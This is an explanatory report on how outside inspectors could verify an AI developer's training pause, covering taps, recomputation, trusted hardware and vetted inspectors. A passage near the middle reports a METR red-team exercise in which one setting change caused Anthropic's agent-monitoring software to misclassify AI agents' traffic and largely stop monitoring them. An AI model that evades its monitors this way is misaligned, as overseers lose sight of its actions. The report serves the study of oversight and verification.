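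*Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that counting chips, capping bandwidth and keeping a detailed registry of jobs would each take less than a year to develop, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves the site less than two. Sensors for the activity of individual chips would take one to three years, partly because manufacturers would have to produce them in large numbers. These estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. The authors call them quick and preliminary and have little confidence in most of them.

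Baker and colleagues, who interviewed experts as well as reviewing the literature, are more cautious about the equipment. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that copy some of the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
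- national intelligence work.

They expect the layers that rely on people to be ready soonest. They think a cheating state could probably get around the others until researchers make substantial progress. Their plan also goes beyond inspection from the outside, since developers would have to declare their weights, data and code, though only to machines designed to keep them confidential.

MIRI's *Summary* of its research, published in March 2026, holds that inspectors could begin counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately. In the full paper, MIRI argues more generally that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away, but an inspector can already confirm a chip's location in person.

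This argument is convincing for checking the presence, wiring and power of the chips. It is less helpful for checking what the chips are doing, because MIRI's researchers envision inspectors relying largely on access to code for that. In one version, inspectors read the code. In another, they read it briefly while the developer runs its usual permitted work, and record the power and network patterns. Afterward they watch only for departures from those patterns, and ask to see the code again if the work changes substantially. The paper suggests that inspectors who see code might live on site and have limited contact with their home country. The developer would still have to trust them with its code.

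AI Frontiers also expects inspectors to make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide, but only with the much deeper access it proposes, so that expectation is little evidence of whether outside signals alone would be enough.

### False logs and disguised training

Because the developer runs the scheduler, it can also falsify the compute log. Wasil and colleagues name doctored logs and concealed hardware as ways to evade a data center inspection. Checking for missing chip-hours would catch only a careless cheater, because a careful one would log the forbidden run as computing for customers and the totals would still add up.

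To catch a false entry, the inspector needs evidence that doesn't come from the scheduler. Baker and colleagues would look for declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that use more power than those jobs need, and physical patterns that don't fit the jobs. Each check requires a good estimate of how the declared job would run, which is hard to make without knowing the code. Recording traffic between the chips, or rerunning a sample of jobs, would be a stricter test, but machines would then have to handle the secret data.

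Software can learn to identify kinds of computing work from power use, network traffic and chip activity, though such detailed telemetry may leak secrets. Hardware-Level Governance reports that classifiers have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The users in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people trying to fool them. Even without cheating, 95 percent may be too low for daily use. If a site ran 1,000 permitted jobs a day and the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, the inspector would have 50 false alarms to investigate every day.

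A cheater can also disguise a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests that slowing the run by about 20 percent, which a state could easily tolerate, might be enough to make some of its external signals look like inference. Caps on connections between groups of chips seem harder to evade, which is a good reason to prefer them to power patterns for detecting a large pretraining run.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training to detect. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that inference makes up so much of reinforcement learning that limits on communication may not distinguish this training from running a model for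 customers.

An inspector has other clues. Answers to customers leave the building, while attempts at training tasks can stay inside, so the volume of outgoing traffic should roughly match the customer work in the log. Paying customers also generate bills. A model's weights stay fixed while it answers questions but change repeatedly during reinforcement learning, so hashes of the weights taken at random times would differ if the model were being trained that way.

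However, developers also use their models for their own work, such as writing software, which may not leave the building or generate a bill. The hashes are also only as trustworthy as the machine that calculates them. An outside inspector could therefore suspect a large reinforcement learning run, but would struggle to prove it or rule it out.

An inspector's task depends on which kinds of training the pause covers. Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of its next model, so its inspector could concentrate on finding one very large run on closely connected chips. If a company promised to stop all training, the inspector would also have to look for reinforcement learning.

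### Checking OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI said in September 2026 that the pause on its most capable models covered not only training but also evaluation and inference with tools (letting a model act through other software, for instance by running code or browsing the web).

An inspector at each of the company's declared sites could have checked fairly well for a new pretraining run, which would have needed thousands of chips working together for weeks. The inspector could have looked for signs of such a run in the cabling, power readings and chip-hours. A medium-sized run would have been harder to judge, because the pause did not cover less capable models and an inspector cannot tell from outside the computation which model a run is meant to improve. Reinforcement learning on an existing model might have been mistaken for running the model for customers.

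Evaluation would have been nearly impossible to detect. Staff evaluate a model by running it on test problems and scoring its answers, which is small-scale inference. If a test occupied 100 chips for a full day, it would use 2,400 chip-hours. That is 0.1 percent of the chip time available at the site in the example above, and honest record-keeping errors could easily be larger.

Inference with tools uses the same chips and weights as ordinary conversation, but some of the model's output goes to other programs instead of a person's screen. If the cluster had no connection to the internet or to other servers, an inspector could confirm that the model had no outside tools. But a cluster that serves customers needs outside connections, and without reading the traffic an inspector could hardly tell a conversation from a model operating a web browser.

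The inspector also could not have told from power or bandwidth whether a server was running one of the most capable models or an older one. OpenAI could have listed the hashes of the models it had paused. It could also have moved their weights to disconnected storage for the inspector to seal, but only if it had withdrawn the models from all use, since the weights would have had to stay on the servers while customers were still using them. The seal would have protected only the copies that OpenAI had declared.

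OpenAI could have made the pause easier to check by defining it in terms of hardware. It could have promised to cap the connections between groups of 128 chips, or to switch off a named cluster and let inspectors seal its power supply. Either step would have stopped large training runs on those machines in a way inspectors could see. But switching off a cluster would also have stopped all permitted work on it, and neither step would have prevented a small team from testing the company's most capable model on a few dozen chips.

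## The case for letting machines handle the secret data

A false entry in a compute log is hard to spot from outside, but anyone who could rerun the job would catch it. If the log says that certain chips spent an hour answering customers' questions, the checker can feed one of those questions to the declared model and see whether the same answer comes out. The checker needs the model's weights and the customer's question to do this, and the developer has good reason to keep both from an inspector. Some researchers would therefore have inspectors guard the equipment and let software that both sides had approved in advance examine anything secret.

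Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification*, an essay for the law and security publication Lawfare, that people notice more than their task requires and can recall it later. Programmers can write code that keeps and passes on only its verdict, and both sides can read all of that code before it runs, but nobody can inspect a person that way. The Oxford report that Harack led adds that operators can wipe a computer's memory and prove they have done so, but cannot do this with a human assessor's memory.

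Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. A system called CIVET analyzes radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. It uses simple hardware and software that both sides developed.

The argument is strongest for algorithmic secrets, which an inspector could memorize, and weaker for weights, because a machine that reruns the model has to hold a full copy. Using machines replaces the risk of a small leak that is hard to prevent with the risk of a much larger one that guards and engineers have a better chance of stopping.

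The inspectorate may have secrets too. Harack gives the example of a test of what a model knows about biological weapons. The test itself may contain dangerous information, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass. Both sides could read the program that runs the test while the questions stayed hidden from the developer. During a pause, the inspectorate would probably also want to hide the signs its software uses to detect disguised training.

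### From network tap to verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, describes a complete verification system for rival states. The design assumes that the developer and its government may be cheating together, and that the inspectorate may be trying to steal the weights. It doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. The equipment would attach to existing AI data centers and should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent.

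The developer first divides its chips into groups, or pods. A pod that only serves customers can be as small as a few hundred chips. Every cable that leaves a pod runs through a network tap, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it. A glass splitter sends part of the fiber's light to the tap and lets the rest continue. When a customer asks a question, the tap receives a copy of the question and of the model's answer. It also receives a copy of everything else on the cable, such as files the pod loads.

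The inspectorate receives only a hash of each batch of traffic in that copy, the same kind of fingerprint that can identify a checkpoint. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment, because the developer still holds the traffic but can't alter it later without creating a mismatch. The developer has no reason to trust the inspectorate's tap, so it gets a copy of everything the tap sends and recalculates the hashes to check that nothing else is going out. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.

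The developer stores the traffic and keeps a manifest, a list of what each stretch contains. Later the inspectorate picks some of the hashes at random and sends its request through a data diode, a one-way link, into an isolated auditing area in the developer's data center. The developer then has to supply the original traffic behind those hashes. If it can't, or if the traffic doesn't match, it fails the check.

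At least three computers in the auditing area separately rerun the customer's job. The developer trusts one, the inspectorate trusts another, and an outside party trusts a third. Each computer can combine fast AI chips, which rerun the job, with a small, simple processor, which compares their answer with the one the developer recorded. The AI chips have no access to the recorded answer, so a rigged chip can't fake a match.

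The answers should agree exactly, but this is hard to achieve because AI chips round off as they add long lists of numbers, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. The developer therefore has to declare the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Of these, only the last changes from moment to moment while a model is in use.

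Finally, the three computers compare results. If all three found nothing wrong, the outgoing message contains only the hashes they checked. If their results differ, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate. A device under the developer's control converts each outgoing message from light to an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself.

The draft includes memory wiping as an option for the developer's servers. The inspectorate fills a server with random data until it is full, then demands randomly chosen pieces back within a deadline. A server secretly keeping something else, such as an undeclared checkpoint, would not have had space for all the random data. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives hours.

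### What a small sample can prove

Recomputing every job could take about as much computing as the original work. A random sample is enough because the inspectorate only has to catch a cheater once. If 1 percent of jobs break the rules, and each check always recognizes a violation, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding one. If only 0.1 percent do, the inspectorate needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. These numbers don't depend on the size of the site.

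Compute accounting would miss a cheater who disguises forbidden training as work for customers. If a cheater did this with 8,300 of the 100,000 chips at a site, 8.3 percent of the logged chip time would be false. If the inspectorate sampled log entries in proportion to chip time, about 35 checks would give it a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

A cleverer cheater would answer real customers on those chips and use the leftover capacity to train a model, so every recomputed answer would match. The draft proposes comparing the computing that the answers required with what the chips could have done in the same time. This comparison would expose a large gap, but chips that serve customers are often partly idle for legitimate reasons, and the research on this step was still unpublished when the draft appeared.

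Recomputation would settle some questions that power readings and cabling leave open. It can show which model produced a given answer. An outside inspector could not have established this during OpenAI's September pause. Recomputation would also make it harder to hide reinforcement learning on a model that was also serving customers, because a model with altered weights would no longer exactly reproduce the declared model's answers.

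The system is much less ready to check training that an agreement permits. The draft proposes starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Chips exchange so much data during training that taps would have to surround a whole cluster or record random fragments of the traffic. If a developer had stopped all training, the machines would only need to confirm that everything running was inference. But Anthropic kept smaller research runs going during its delay, and the system could not yet confirm the company's description of them.

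A zero-knowledge proof might eventually replace the auditing area. It proves mathematically that someone ran a computation correctly, while revealing nothing about the secret inputs. The developer would produce the proof, so the inspectorate's machines would never touch the weights. These proofs are slow to produce. In one system, proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on one chip.

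By the draft's arithmetic, 100 chips from a fleet of 200,000 could still produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them passed, that would show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. A model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged these proofs impractical at scale, and nobody has yet combined them with the exact rounding that recomputation needs.

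### A data center under joint control

Harack and colleagues propose moving the checking out of the developer's building. Devices on the developer's network, or the AI chips themselves, would produce commitments as they worked. The underlying data would later travel encrypted to a data center that both sides had inspected, preferably in a country not strongly aligned with either. In one version, each side adds its own layer of encryption so that neither can read the data on the way. Approved code would then compare the data with the commitments, run tests and report the result to both sides. The data center would delete the data afterward.

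Nothing could enter or leave this building unless both sides agreed. Because someone might still attack or seize the building, each side could reserve the right to wipe or destroy every data storage device inside.

With local auditing areas, secret data never leaves the developer's premises, even in encrypted form. But every site needs its own equipment, and weights could leak from each set. A joint data center needs fewer guards overall, though it could hold secrets from several developers and would be a more attractive target. For a pause at one company, local equipment seems easier to accept, since the company already guards the building.

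Harack and colleagues think construction of a joint center could start immediately. They also say that its main security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and that the prospects for AI verification would change considerably if the center proved infeasible. Even a working center would have trouble with models that use outside tools such as the internet, because those tools can carry data in and out unseen.

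### Trusted execution environments

Recent AI chips already have a feature that could do part of this work, called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of the chip that runs agreed code and keeps its data hidden even from the machine's operator. In a process called attestation, the chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of which code it is running, and an inspectorate can check the signature from anywhere. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer this kind of protection, which the industry calls confidential computing.

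In December 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined published an account of trying the approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to Harack, the demonstration showed how the participants could inspect one another's code and then run it on private data from several organizations. Each side could see the code and the result but not the other's data.

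Harack believes that companies could apply this at scale today. His essay doesn't give the size of the model or the data, so it is better evidence that the method can protect both sides than that it would work on a frontier model. The partners also took part willingly in a single exchange, whereas inspectors checking a pause have to know what every chip was doing all day. A chip's attestation that it ran an approved job in the morning doesn't show whether it trained a forbidden model in the afternoon, so inspectors would need another way to account for the rest of its time.

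In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne calls the existing technologies a patchwork. Engineers would have to extend them across an entire data center and combine them with tamper-evident cameras and access controls. Governments also need precise standards before they can require such a system or reach agreements about it.

It is doubtful that these chips would hold up well against an attack by a state. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not have great powers in mind. That distinction is of limited help here, since Harris and Harris expect states to go after the weights of leading commercial models. Harack and colleagues also point out that Nvidia, like other chipmakers, did not design its Hopper protection to stop sophisticated physical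 attacks. Guards and cameras around the chips would make such attacks harder, and would matter most where the inspectorate's own state is the suspected thief.

### What the resident inspector would still do

A tap is useless if the developer has run another cable around it, so someone has to watch the installation, seal the devices and keep looking for bypasses. *A system overview* calls for continuous monitoring of the taps' cabling, the perimeter, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Inspectors would also replace randomly chosen splitters and diodes with spares and examine the originals under a microscope or in a laboratory.

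An inspector would also have to witness repairs, because opening a pod gives the developer a chance to add something. Harack and colleagues say researchers still need to study how much this would slow a data center. They expect inspectors to be busy at the start and then return only for repairs, challenges and random checks, because frequent inspection of millions of chips would be infeasible. At a large site, though, repairs alone might justify a permanent inspector.

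Harack and colleagues are optimistic about what an inspector using only human senses would learn. The inspector would see the building's layout, hardware and connections, which are what the inspector came to check.

But the inspector would have more opportunity to tamper with equipment than one confined to the gatehouse. *A system overview* lists compromised inspectors and guards as one way a rival state could get secrets out. The developer could insist on teams of inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another.

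### Chips that nobody can fully inspect

Whoever makes a verification device could hide a weakness in its chips. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and the change would be very hard to see even with an electron microscope. Advanced chips contain tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine every transistor without destroying the chip, or to prove that the remaining chips are identical to the destroyed one.

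According to *A system overview*, arms control researchers spent thirty years trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for nuclear inspections, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. The draft therefore gives each side its own computer. Both sides need to trust only the splitters, diodes and enclosures, which have no computing parts and are much easier to inspect.

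In *Part III* of a study of processors that would sit beside AI chips and monitor them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose other remedies. Rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Alternatively, the two sides could design one processor together and justify every choice, which would make a deliberate weakness harder to insert unnoticed. Each bloc would have representatives at the factories, so the scheme would need resident inspectors there too.

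Aarne and Petrie would also run extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of at least one being in the sample would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

Large-scale training in breach of an agreement would require altering many devices, but Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a powerful model may require altering only one. The sample would miss a single altered device 99.9 percent of the time. Random testing therefore does much more to enforce the pause than to protect the weights.

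### Secrets inside the checking equipment

The auditing computers would work on readable weights and customer data, and the inspectorate would control at least one of these computers. *A system overview* warns that a leak of even a few bits from this area could matter. Each time a rigged computer deliberately reported a wrong result, it could stop a message from going out, and the missing message would leak one bit. Under the draft, both sides would agree on how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.

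At one bit per fault, copying 810 gigabytes of weights would take about 6.5 trillion faults, so this is not a practical way to steal a model. But a spy could use a single bit to learn, for example, whether a certain name appears in a customer's files. The auditing area might occupy only three racks, which guards can watch much more closely than a whole data center.

The taps also create a more ordinary risk for the developer, the theft of stored customer data. A commitment is only useful if the developer can later produce the traffic behind it, so the developer would have to either store customers' questions and answers that it might otherwise delete or be able to reproduce the traffic exactly. If it stores them, a longer period for checks would mean a larger archive for thieves to target.

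### How much of the system exists

In 2026 the complete design in *A system overview* had not been built, and its author was asking for criticism before any laboratory tests. Its parts are at very different stages of development.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps at stock exchanges and telephone companies | Versions that rival states could rely on; proof that they work on the fastest links |
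| Commitments | Hashing methods in everyday use | Agreement on how much traffic each hash should cover |
| Recomputation | Exact reruns of inference on a model with 4 billion weights | Faster software; a practical method for training |
| Auditing area | Similar systems for warhead inspection | A working prototype that has survived attacks |
| Memory wiping | Early experiments | Reliable tests on AI servers |
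| Trusted execution environments | Protection in chips already on sale | Resistance to state attackers; standards for a whole data center |
| Jointly controlled data center | A concept | Robust security; a host country |

The draft calls for equipment that engineers could deploy in weeks or months. Harack and colleagues think devices separate from the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused effort, much less than the complete system. These are hopes and estimates, since nobody has built either system at scale. Even on the fastest of these timelines, work that began when a six-week pause was announced would have little chance of finishing before the pause ended. A developer that wanted to prove such a pause this way would need the equipment in place beforehand.

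### When a check fails

A mismatch could mean that the developer cheated, that the software has a bug or that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. An inspectorate that treated every mismatch as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. If it dismissed too many, it could miss real cheating. One commenter on the draft argued that a cheater would not need to avoid the random checks if it kept its mismatches within the normal rate of false alarms until the inspectorate learned to ignore them.

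This is a bigger problem for rules that require judgment, such as whether a job counts as permitted research, than for rules with a definite test, such as whether a model is on an approved list. The draft would leave those judgments to AI programs that can make mistakes. It calls for an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches but does not supply one.

Harack and colleagues would let human assessors settle disputes that the code can't resolve. With the developer's consent, an assessor would read the disputed material inside the jointly controlled data center and send out a single bit for each judgment. In these rare cases, the developer would have to trust someone who can remember what they read.

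## The case for vetted inspectors with deep access

A developer that would let a human assessor read disputed material on rare occasions could also let one do so every day. Supporters of deep access think it should. They argue that outside signals miss too much, and that people can keep secrets if their employer vets them carefully, limits what each one sees and monitors them. An inspector with deep access could read training code, question the engineers who wrote it and ask what an unexplained job was for. This would help most with questions that power readings and cabling can't settle, such as whether a job counts as permitted research.

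Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case for such access in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They propose giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, usually in the developer's own offices. They focus mainly on how companies use AI models internally, but suggest that the same method could check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

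Supporters' best example is from March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify the agents' traffic, so it was much less likely to monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the claim that insiders find things outsiders would miss. But Anthropic wanted METR to find its flaws, whereas a developer hiding a training run would prepare its staff and paperwork for inspectors.

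Charnock and colleagues also argue that deep access can be safer on site than from a distance. A remote evaluator needs passwords or keys that work over the internet, and attackers often steal those. An evaluator on site can instead use the developer's own computers in a locked room. Charnock and colleagues accept that this evaluator will come across more secrets, sometimes by accident, such as by overhearing a conversation. But they say an evaluator under strict rules may be less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than an employee, who can often change jobs. This is a good answer to a developer worried about rival companies, but a weaker one to the threat from a hostile state, which could recruit an inspector who stays in the same job.

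### Bank examiners as a model

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. According to its handbook for examiners, *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), the OCC assigns examiners to work full time at the largest and most complex banks. At each large bank, an examiner-in-charge leads a team that supervises the bank daily, assesses risks continuously, and talks regularly with managers and directors. Every national bank also gets a full on-site review, generally every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC's *Examinations Overview*. Examiners have this access by law, so a bank can't withdraw it.

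The examiners' confidentiality rules cover nearly everything the agency creates or obtains in its work, including examination reports and letters to the bank. A bank generally needs the agency's permission to disclose even a report about itself, as the OCC (2026) explains in a proposal to change these rules. The agency reasons that supervision depends on candor. If banks feared leaks, they would share less with examiners, and examiners would hesitate to put serious criticism in writing. A leaked criticism could also frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

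The OCC now thinks the rules put too much weight on secrecy. It has proposed letting banks share some supervisory information without permission, for example while negotiating a merger, and removing a reference to criminal penalties that it says discourages lawful disclosure. These changes mainly affect what banks may share, and an AI inspectorate could write stricter rules. But a developer that admitted inspectors under one set of confidentiality rules could not be sure the government would keep those rules.

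Other rules deal with conflicts of interest. The OCC periodically moves its examiners-in-charge to other banks, partly to keep them objective. Charnock and colleagues note that certain senior examiners must also wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. This discourages them from going easy on a future employer. An AI developer would worry at least as much about an inspector leaving for a competitor, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before joining a competitor too. If leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, much of what the inspector knew would be out of date after a year. Rotation, however, exposes the developer's secrets to more people.

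Specialists have also questioned whether examiners should be based at the banks they supervise. American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* describes a review, requested by the head of the OCC, in which international regulators recommended moving resident examiners out of the biggest banks. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined how the OCC guards against regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the industry instead of the public, and made nine recommendations. A captured inspector at an AI data center might accept a weak explanation for 200,000 missing chip-hours, even without ever leaking a secret.

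Outsiders at AI companies have much less power than bank examiners. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) finds that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. The paper adds that bank supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and became binding only when legislators wrote it into law. A voluntary inspectorate could therefore be a reasonable start, but its inspectors would know that they might lose their access if they asked too many awkward questions.

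### What a security clearance adds

A government inspectorate could also require its inspectors to hold security clearances. In the United States, an applicant fills in a questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers against official records and interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then decide whether the applicant is an acceptable risk, a step called adjudication.

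ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reports that defense contractors' staff now wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance: 20 days to open the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance, one grade lower, takes 197 days. If an inspector applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day a developer announced a six-week pause, the pause would end less than a quarter of the way through the average investigation.

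The trend in clearance times is hard to read because officials recently changed how they measure it. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance?* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret at the end of 2025, but that figure covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. On the same older measure, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for the investigation alone for high-risk positions, down from 157. The GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose consistently between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. Even if investigations are now getting faster, adjudication still takes up more than half of the current 243 days.

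An inspectorate could fill its posts faster by letting people start before their vetting is finished, or by hiring people who already hold clearances. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people going through vetting start work before a final decision, once fingerprints and other quick checks come back clean. This seems a poor way to choose someone who will read training code. Hiring people who are already cleared is the better option, since the American military takes only about two days to accept a cleared worker from another part of the department. To check short pauses, an inspectorate would need a reserve of cleared specialists before anyone announced a pause.

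A background investigation is good at finding things that leave a record or that other people know about, such as large debts, arrests and hidden foreign relatives. It can't establish what someone will do in three years, and people who passed one have leaked secrets. The government used to repeat the investigation every few years. It now relies mostly on continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking records for new problems. About 984,000 contractor employees are in this system, according to ClearanceJobs. Officials still have to investigate the alerts, and the backlog of alerts that need further work tripled in one quarter of 2026, from about 9,000 to 27,000. Some of the people flagged keep working in trusted jobs while their alerts are pending. An inspector who agrees to help a foreign intelligence service may not trigger an alert.

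Clearances are little use between rival states, because a clearance is partly a judgment that someone is loyal to the country that grants it. An American clearance might reassure Anthropic about an inspector, but it would give Beijing a reason to distrust the same person. Neither government would open its files so the other could check its decision, and American investigators would have little chance of interviewing a Chinese inspector's neighbors in Shanghai.

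### Inspectors from rival countries

An international inspectorate therefore needs another way to decide who may enter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lets each state accept or refuse inspectors individually. The agency tells the state the name, nationality, qualifications and grade of each person it proposes, and the state has 30 days to answer. If the state refuses, the agency proposes someone else, and a state that accepts an inspector can withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's director general can refer the matter to its governing board. Charnock and colleagues note that states have the right to refuse inspectors partly to protect industrial secrets.

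Under a similar rule for AI, each government could check a proposed inspector against its own intelligence files without relying on another country's clearance. The files might contain little about a young engineer who had never worked abroad, but the government could refuse anyone it was unsure of.

Iran has used its right to reject inspectors many times. In January 2007 it asked the IAEA to withdraw 38 of them (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors*, 2010). In June 2010 it rejected two more who had recently inspected its sites, saying their reporting was wrong. The agency replied that its report was fully accurate and that it had full confidence in both inspectors (IAEA, *Inspectors in Iran*, 2010). In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several others, whom Grossi described as among the agency's most experienced experts,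 with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment (*IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, 2023).

A state can therefore use a right meant to protect its secrets to exclude the inspectors most likely to catch it cheating. This would probably do more damage in AI, where few people could recognize a disguised training run. An agreement might limit the problem by requiring each state to keep a minimum number of accepted specialists for every post, so that it couldn't refuse one without approving another.

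The IAEA is an imperfect precedent for deep access. Its inspectors work at agreed "strategic points" in a nuclear facility, and the state may send escorts with them. Bank examiners see far more, but they work for the bank's own government. Neither arrangement gives a rival country's nationals deep access to commercial secrets, which an international inspectorate of this kind would need.

### Dividing the secrets

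An inspectorate can limit the damage from a bad hire by restricting how much each person knows, which is called compartmentalization. METR, which handles unreleased models from competing developers, has published an account of how it does this, current as of February 17, 2026. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even inside the organization. Labels on documents and chat channels show the level, so staff don't have to remember it.

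At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, what it can do, or when the tests will happen. They give the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer "the playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows the real name. Only these researchers can run the model or read its output. Each evaluation has its own private copy of METR's code.

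METR also restricts logins to most of its services to approved devices, allows only approved programs on its computers, and uses software to detect unusual access to data. It checks backgrounds and references when hiring, and new staff practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Its list of easy mistakes includes letting meeting titles appear on the screen outside a conference room and telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model. Listeners can learn something from which questions staff answer with a denial.

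METR designed these rules mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems, though it says they also reduce the danger from insiders. State spies would be harder to guard against. A codename couldn't hide the developer's identity from an inspector in the developer's building, but it could hide which model a job belonged to.

Some developers already divide their own secrets in a similar way. In 2025 Anthropic announced "multiple clearance levels" and role-based permissions for its employees, according to NBC Los Angeles. An inspector could be one more role in such a system, but the agreement would have to fix the inspector's permissions so that the developer couldn't reduce them at will. A company's clearance also involves less vetting than a government's, because a company can't search intelligence files.

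Testing agreements in the United States offer some evidence that developers will trust officials with sensitive models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that five developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreements with the main federal agency for testing AI. The agency has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers also give the agency versions with weaker safeguards, which could be dangerous if misused. But officials can test what a model does without reading its weights or training code, so these agreements don't show that developers would let an inspector read either.

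### A team of six

Suppose six inspectors work at the site from the earlier examples, which has 100,000 chips and draws about 130 megawatts when busy. Four of them each collect one kind of evidence. The other two, who come from different countries, compare the four reports and must agree on the final judgment. Because this team has deep access, the inspector who checks the logs can also read the code of any job that looks unusual.

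| Inspector | What the inspector sees | What a recruited inspector could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Serial numbers, racks, repairs, camera footage | Site layout; number and types of chips |
| Power | Meters, cooling, backup generators | When large jobs start and stop; where to sabotage the supply |
| Logs | Job records and the code of selected jobs | Algorithmic secrets; research priorities |
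| Network | Cables, speed of links, volume of traffic | Design of the cluster; routes for a later hack |
| Final judgment (two people) | Reports from the other four | What the team suspects and which tricks it has failed to notice |

Nobody on the team needs a copy of the weights, and only the log inspector sees code. Suppose each inspector has a 2 percent chance of being a spy. If all six could read the code, the chance of at least one spy among them would be 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 percent. Because only one can read it, the chance is 2 percent. The real benefit would be smaller, because a foreign intelligence service that learned how the team divided its work would concentrate on the log inspector.

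Dividing the work also makes cheating harder to notice. Suppose a developer uses 30,000 chips for forbidden training from midnight to six in the morning, but the compute log shows them as idle. The log inspector sees an ordinary quiet night. The power inspector sees a steady 130 megawatts, which is normal for a busy site. The chip inspector finds every chip in its place, and the network inspector sees heavy traffic between groups of chips, which permitted research could also produce. All four can honestly report that they found nothing wrong. An inspector who saw both the log and the power reading could notice the contradiction, because power use should have dropped if the chips were idle.

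The two people who make the final judgment would catch this only if the reports contained hourly figures. To catch a false entry for a few racks, they would also need figures for each part of the site. With one figure from each of the four inspectors, every hour, for every group of 128 chips, they would receive

100,000 ÷ 128 × 24 × 4 = 75,000 figures a day.

Software could easily compare the reports. But the two judges would then have a detailed record of when and where the developer does its work, and a spy would have good reason to recruit one of them. Less detailed reports would reveal fewer secrets to the judges but cause them to miss more contradictions.

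### Costs of vetting and compartmentalization

Inspectors would check one another less under this system. A log inspector who took a bribe from the developer could approve a false entry, and nobody else on the team would have read the code behind it. A second log inspector would make this harder but would double the number of inspectors who see the code.

Vetting also shrinks an already small pool of experts. An inspector has to understand frontier training, pass a background check, accept much lower pay than a developer would offer and agree not to join a competitor for a time. American clearances are generally open only to citizens, which rules out many researchers at American laboratories. Charnock and colleagues say that relatively few organizations are qualified to do embedded assessments. An earlier paper, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*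 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), warns that evaluators who visit several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Using a separate team for each developer would prevent that but require more people from the same small pool.

These inspectors would also be slow to replace, and they couldn't easily cover for one another, since the power inspector isn't allowed to read the logs. Keeping all six posts staffed day and night would take about 25 people working 40 hours a week. If each served two years, about 12 would leave every year. A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, so roughly eight replacements would be waiting for one at any given time. The inspectorate could save staff by leaving some posts empty at night, but the developer would soon learn which posts were empty.

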